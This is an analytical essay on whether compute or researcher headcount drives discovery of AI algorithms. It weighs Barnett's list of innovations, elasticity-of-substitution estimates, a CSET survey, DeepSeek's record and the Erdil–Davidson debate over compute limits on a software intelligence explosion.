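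A fairer comparison would divide each sector's innovations by all the compute it used for experiments. On the unadjusted list, universities produced more innovations per unit of compute if companies used more than about 4.1 times as much in total. That seems likely for recent years. OpenAI alone spent $4.5 billion in 2024 on compute for everything except final training runs, so universities worldwide would have needed to spend more than $1.1 billion to keep the ratio below 4.1, and even more if other companies' spending were included. Most of the innovations on the list date from before 2024, and the comparison is less clear for those years because both sectors used much less compute and nobody recorded a total for either.

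A lab may also use some of its compute to develop innovations it doesn't publish. Some of OpenAI's spending in 2024, for example, presumably went towards o1's unpublished algorithm. Dividing the number of methods OpenAI published by its total spending would make the lab look less productive than it was, because the total would include the cost of developing that algorithm but the count would leave the algorithm out.

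## Whether compute or researcher numbers drive discovery

Companies invented about four-fifths of the methods on Barnett's list. They ran larger experiments than universities, but fewer of their researchers publish. People have concluded from facts like these that compute drives discovery, that the number of researchers hardly matters, or that compute isn't the limit. Each conclusion depends on an assumption that a count of innovations can't test.

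### Compute-rich labs lead, so compute drives discovery

The facts behind this argument are fairly sound, since compute-rich labs invented about half to two-thirds of the methods on Barnett's list. The argument also depends on the assumption that compute is the main difference between these labs and other research groups, and so must explain their lead.

The Transformer is an obvious objection, because its reported experiments didn't need Google's huge stock of chips.

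A defender of the argument can reply that researchers report only the experiments that worked. Suppose each variant of a design has a 1% chance of being a real improvement. A team that can try 100 variants has a 63% chance of finding at least one improvement, while a team that can try five has a 5% chance. Plentiful compute would then help a great deal even if every experiment were small. The reply is plausible, but only a lab's internal records could show how many variants it tried.

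### Universities have more researchers but originate less

One argument that researcher numbers matter little is that universities are behind companies, even though more academics than company employees publish AI research.

Most of those academics work on something other than methods for language models, which weakens the comparison. Low output from academics who lack compute may also mean that researchers need compute to be productive, but it doesn't show that more researchers would make no difference at a lab with plenty of chips.

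Universities have only one of the eight architecture entries on Barnett's list, even though many good ideas may need little equipment. If thousands of academics had tried to develop new architectures, this would suggest that the number of researchers matters little, but nobody has counted how many did.

The labs' hiring suggests that the number of researchers matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. These companies are best placed to judge what an extra researcher contributes, and they kept hiring. The headcounts include sales and office staff, so they are only a rough guide to research hiring.

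### Universities succeed with little compute

FlashAttention and direct preference optimization came from university groups with a tiny fraction of a large lab's compute, and large labs adopted both. Some people conclude that compute can't be what limits discovery.

The examples show that some valuable discoveries need little compute, but not that most do, because academics choose problems they have enough compute to work on. Discoveries that need little compute may also depend on a model that somebody else used a lot of compute to train. For example, Stanford researchers needed trained language models to develop direct preference optimization.

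Tamay Besiroglu, who previously helped run Epoch AI, made a similar point about reasoning models in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had observed that teaching a model to reason seemed to take only about 1% more compute. Besiroglu replied that this step looks easy only because the underlying models now exist. In 2015, he said, a team would first have needed tens of thousands of GPUs and trillions of tokens of text to build a model that could be taught to reason.

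There is good reason to doubt that compute is a hard limit on progress. Progress can continue if enough innovations need little compute, even if others need a lot, and future researchers can use the large models that already exist. A million AI researchers could concentrate on problems that need few chips. How far that would take them depends on how many such problems remain, which we can't tell from past successes.

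### Other differences between labs and universities

A large budget buys other things besides compute. The table lists other explanations for the labs' lead, each with a comparison that would help separate its effect from that of compute.

| Difference | How it could explain the labs' lead | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Labs hire academics who already have influential papers | The same people before and after their access to compute changes |
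| Pay | High salaries attract good researchers and keep them | Companies with similar pay but different numbers of chips |
| Engineering support | Specialists build software that makes each experiment faster | University groups with and without full-time engineers |
| Data | Private data and millions of users reveal problems that outsiders can't see | Innovations that need only public data |
| Team size | Large teams can combine more skills and try more ideas | Teams of similar size in both sectors |
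| Research aims | Labs work on language models because they sell them | Only the academic groups that have the same aim |
| Success attracting compute | A discovery helps a lab to raise money for chips | Whether the chips arrived before or after the discovery |

Talent is probably the hardest of these factors to separate from compute, as Noam Shazeer's record at Google illustrates. Good researchers go where the compute is, partly because they expect to do better work there.

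Different research aims could explain much of the gap, even if ability and equipment were equal, because academics who work on subjects like robot navigation count as AI researchers but contribute nothing to Barnett's list.

### Why sector totals can't separate the inputs

The totals are weak evidence about causes, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the number of innovations is proportional to L^a K^b, where L is the number of researchers and K is their compute. The exponents measure how much each input matters. With compute fixed, doubling the researchers doubles the innovations if a = 1, raises them by 41% if a = 0.5, and has no effect if a = 0.

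Now suppose companies have seven times as many innovations as universities, a fifth as many researchers and 100 times as much compute. All three are round numbers chosen for illustration. Nobody has reliable totals for the two inputs, and the plain count on Barnett's list gives 4.1 instead of seven. The figures imply that

7 = (1/5)^a × 100^b, so b = (ln 7 + a ln 5) / ln 100.

This is one equation with two unknowns. Any value of a has a matching value of b that fits perfectly.

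| Assumed effect of researchers (a) | Effect of compute (b) if companies have 7 times as many innovations | Effect of compute (b) if they have 4.1 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Doubling compute raises innovation by 34% if b, the exponent on compute, is 0.42, and by 71% if it is 0.77. The more researchers matter, the more compute must matter too, because it has to make up for the companies' smaller workforce.

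Researcher quality could also explain the gap. If each company researcher achieved as much as 35 academics, companies would have seven times as many effective researchers. With a = 1, this would explain the whole gap, and b would be zero.

Differences in research aims could explain much of the ratio of 35. If only a tenth of the academics work on language-model methods, and all the company researchers do, companies have twice as many relevant people. Each company researcher would then need to be only 3.5 times as productive as a relevant academic to explain the gap without compute. Better engineering support and selective hiring might plausibly account for that difference.

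More years of data wouldn't necessarily separate the effects of staff and compute, because companies have increased both together. Researchers need cases in which one changed much more than the other.

### How easily one input can replace the other

The formula L^a K^b is also limited as a way to predict what AI researchers would do. It assumes that each doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage, even if compute never grows, and real research may not work like that.

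The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company with σ = 0.5 will use about 5% more compute per researcher. With σ = 2, it will use about 20% more. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula L^a K^b always has σ = 1.

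A more general formula for research output allows other values:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. The next table shows the effect of increasing labour a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs.

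| σ | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |

A modest change in σ therefore has a large effect on the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on how much compute limits research today. With σ = 0.7, the ceiling is 5 if compute's weight is 0.5, about 43 if the weight is 0.2, and 1.7 if it is 0.8.

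Even without a ceiling, progress could slow because ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the growth rate of efficiency A as θA^(−β)E^λ, where E is research effort. A large β means ideas quickly get harder to find, and a large λ means extra effort helps a lot. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency also doubles research effort. Growth then speeds up only if r = λ/β is above 1.

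The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. Its median estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but each relied on a single figure for average progress. The estimates use one measure of research effort, so they don't separate the effects of labour and compute. For Stockfish, that measure was the number of tests developers ran, and running tests requires both.

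### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. They collected data on staff, wages, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies minimize their costs, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is here the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. The slope gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like easy substitutes.

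The result reverses if research depends on the number of large experiments instead of the total FLOP. If a company's research compute grows tenfold, but so does the compute needed to train its largest model, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a model that divides research compute by training compute. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies didn't replace experiments with labour. This model gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

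Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They took that ratio from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute that year as on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio were constant, because it would change only the constant in the equation, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort σ badly.

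The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the model of frontier experiments most, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the model seems to fit so well (R² = 0.98).

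Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks are less reassuring than they suggest. Using only data from 2020 onwards, the raw-compute estimate of the elasticity of substitution falls from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. Calculating compute prices another way gives 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but at 0.89 compute and researchers are complements, so increasing only one of them can raise progress only up to a ceiling, while at 2.58 there is no such ceiling.

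Another weakness is that the method infers how research works from what companies buy, without measuring discoveries. Companies may have bought more compute after 2020 mainly because scaling laws predicted that larger models would be better. Compute prices fell over the same period, so the regression could wrongly attribute those purchases to lower prices and overstate how easily compute can replace researchers.

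Forecasters have had to fill this gap with assumptions. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ to 1, then tests whether its results hold if scientists are harder to replace with compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, treats experiment compute as the only input, partly to keep the model simple. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 126-fold with an exponent of 0.7, but has no effect if compute is the only input.

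### What researchers say limits them

CSET surveyed AI researchers about their projects in June and July 2022 (*Compute Survey 2022*). In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from more than 500 participants. The participants were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, and academics and people in industry mostly gave similar answers.

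Other answers from the same survey make compute look more important. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary, reports that 59% of respondents named compute as the main driver of AI progress over the previous ten years. Only 40% expected it to be the main driver over the next ten, with more favouring algorithms. Asked why they had revised projects, over three-quarters mentioned problems getting enough compute.

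These answers are compatible. A researcher may think that compute drove the field's progress but find it harder to hire a good colleague than to get the four GPUs their own project needs. Someone who gave up on training large models years ago may also no longer feel short of compute, although the shortage still determines what they work on.

A bigger problem here is that CSET surveyed the whole field, which includes many people whose work needs little compute. Micah Musser, the lead author of its report on the survey, argued that policy should suit this wider field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models." That is reasonable for policy, but the innovations on Barnett's list come from those anomalous models.

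The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release and the large increase in spending that followed. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CSET itself warned that self-interest could affect how researchers rate the importance of their own contribution. Researchers who design algorithms have a reason to expect algorithms to matter most.

### DeepSeek as a test case

A lab with excellent researchers and relatively few chips would be a good test of how much discovery depends on compute, and DeepSeek is the closest known example. American export controls limited its access to the best chips. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, compared with 30.84 million on more powerful H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

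Barnett's list includes five methods that DeepSeek developed for its own models and four that Meta developed for its own. If innovation rose with the square root of compute, Meta's elevenfold advantage would have given it about 3.3 times as many methods as DeepSeek. It seems that either compute matters less than that or DeepSeek's researchers made up for the difference.

This comparison has serious weaknesses. The GPU hours cover only final training runs, not experiments. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek may have described more of its methods than Meta did. Without figures for DeepSeek's research staff and total compute, nobody can say how productive it was per person or per chip.

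DeepSeek's shortage of chips probably affected what it looked for. Multi-head latent attention saves memory, and training with 8-bit numbers lets each chip do more computation. A company short of chips has the strongest reason to look for such methods, so the shortage may have led to more efficiency innovations than a plentiful supply would have. It may also have prevented other kinds of discoveries.

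Josephson draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, and that export controls will therefore slow the discovery of similar methods. DeepSeek was not a university group, and it trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s. Its record is good evidence that a lab can make important discoveries without the most compute in the world, but poor evidence about what a lab could do with only a few dozen chips.

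### Feedback loops and research spending

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) derived their 15% threshold for an acceleration without extra people or chips from a condition that multiplies three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth rate of research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable
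- how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve

Acceleration sustains itself if the return to research, the effect of better algorithms on capability and the effect of capability on research effort multiply to more than 1. Researchers estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so they put the return to research at about 1. They put the effect of better algorithms on capability at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

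The comparison figure of 9% per point is based on an estimate by Anthropic engineers that AI had made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and a 9% gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold.

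This calculation can't show whether researchers or compute matter more. Staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, but Cunningham and colleagues treat both as tripling. When two inputs grow at the same rate, their weighted average grows at that rate too, so the result would be the same whether compute accounted for 10% of research effort or 90%.

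How companies divide their spending gives some information about the weights. In theory, a cost-minimizing company divides its budget in proportion to how much an extra 1% of each input would add to output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay. With σ = 1, an exponent of one-third would turn a thousandfold increase in labour into a tenfold increase in output, compared with a 126-fold increase for an exponent of 0.7. But spending shares reflect the value of adding a little more of each input to today's mix, so they don't show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold.

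AI labour also blurs the distinction between compute and researcher numbers, because AI systems that do research run on chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab that runs more AI systems as researchers has less compute left for their experiments unless it buys more chips or reduces the compute the models need.

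### The dispute over a compute limit

People who expect compute to limit an acceleration mainly point to the need for large experiments. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that if thinking increased vastly while compute and data stayed mostly unchanged, the lack of compute and data would soon limit progress. He believes the most important software innovations took experiment compute to discover and seem to work only at large scale. The Transformer doesn't fit the claim about scale very well, since it already beat older systems in small tests, although its advantage grew with scale.

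In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu argued from the history of AI capabilities. Over ten years, training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and a major new ability arrived with about every three orders of magnitude. He thought perhaps three or four more remained before the cost became a significant share of world output. But he also noted that the abilities arrived about every three years. The same history would fit a theory in which years of human research mattered most, because people were doing research throughout.

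Tom Davidson argues the opposite in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He responds to an Epoch AI post that cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which he calculates would limit AI software progress to about six times today's speed. His ceiling is slightly higher than the one in the table above because he rounds ρ to −0.4.

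Davidson objects that the factory estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Predicting the effect of a million AI researchers means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around a plentiful input. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganize their work in days.

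He also argues that AI researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. The survey was very small and asked about a hypothetical workforce, but factory data contain no comparable evidence.

The most important disagreement is about experiments. Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. This benefit disappears in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model because better algorithms also make the largest training runs more capable, and the number of experiments at that size stays the same. Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade with no visible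 slowdown in algorithmic progress.

That is one of the few cases in which one input fell while others grew, so it is useful evidence against a strict limit, but only if we know that progress didn't slow. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, caution that estimates of software progress rely on averages over long periods and often assume a constant rate. They also note that measures of a lab's own staff and compute leave out the outside research it uses. Some of the discoveries that kept progress steady may have come from universities.

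Davidson estimates that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Much of his reasoning rests on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible and that even 30 times seems low. He acknowledges that someone who believes research depends on large experiments could accept a low ceiling.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress could stall even with abundant labour and compute. Researchers have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, and current tools limit how many can do this usefully. The stall could last until there were better tools for managing teams of AI agents.

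The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next decade, while the stock of compute no more than doubles. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. If efficiency normally triples every year, a full year of progress at ten times the normal speed would multiply it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Davidson's scenario therefore requires roughly the same speed as Erdil's for longer, yet Davidson considers it at least as likely.

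Davidson and Daniel Eth had argued earlier in 2025 that automating AI research might set off such an acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that the acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimate of σ inconclusive. To test the disagreement directly, they propose that a lab randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, though they note that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

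Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to give a clear answer. With equal weights on labour and compute, it would raise output by 33% if σ = 0.5, by 41% if σ = 1 and by 47% if σ = 2.58, and few managers could reliably tell these apart. A tenfold increase would multiply output by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, differences that a well-run experiment might detect.
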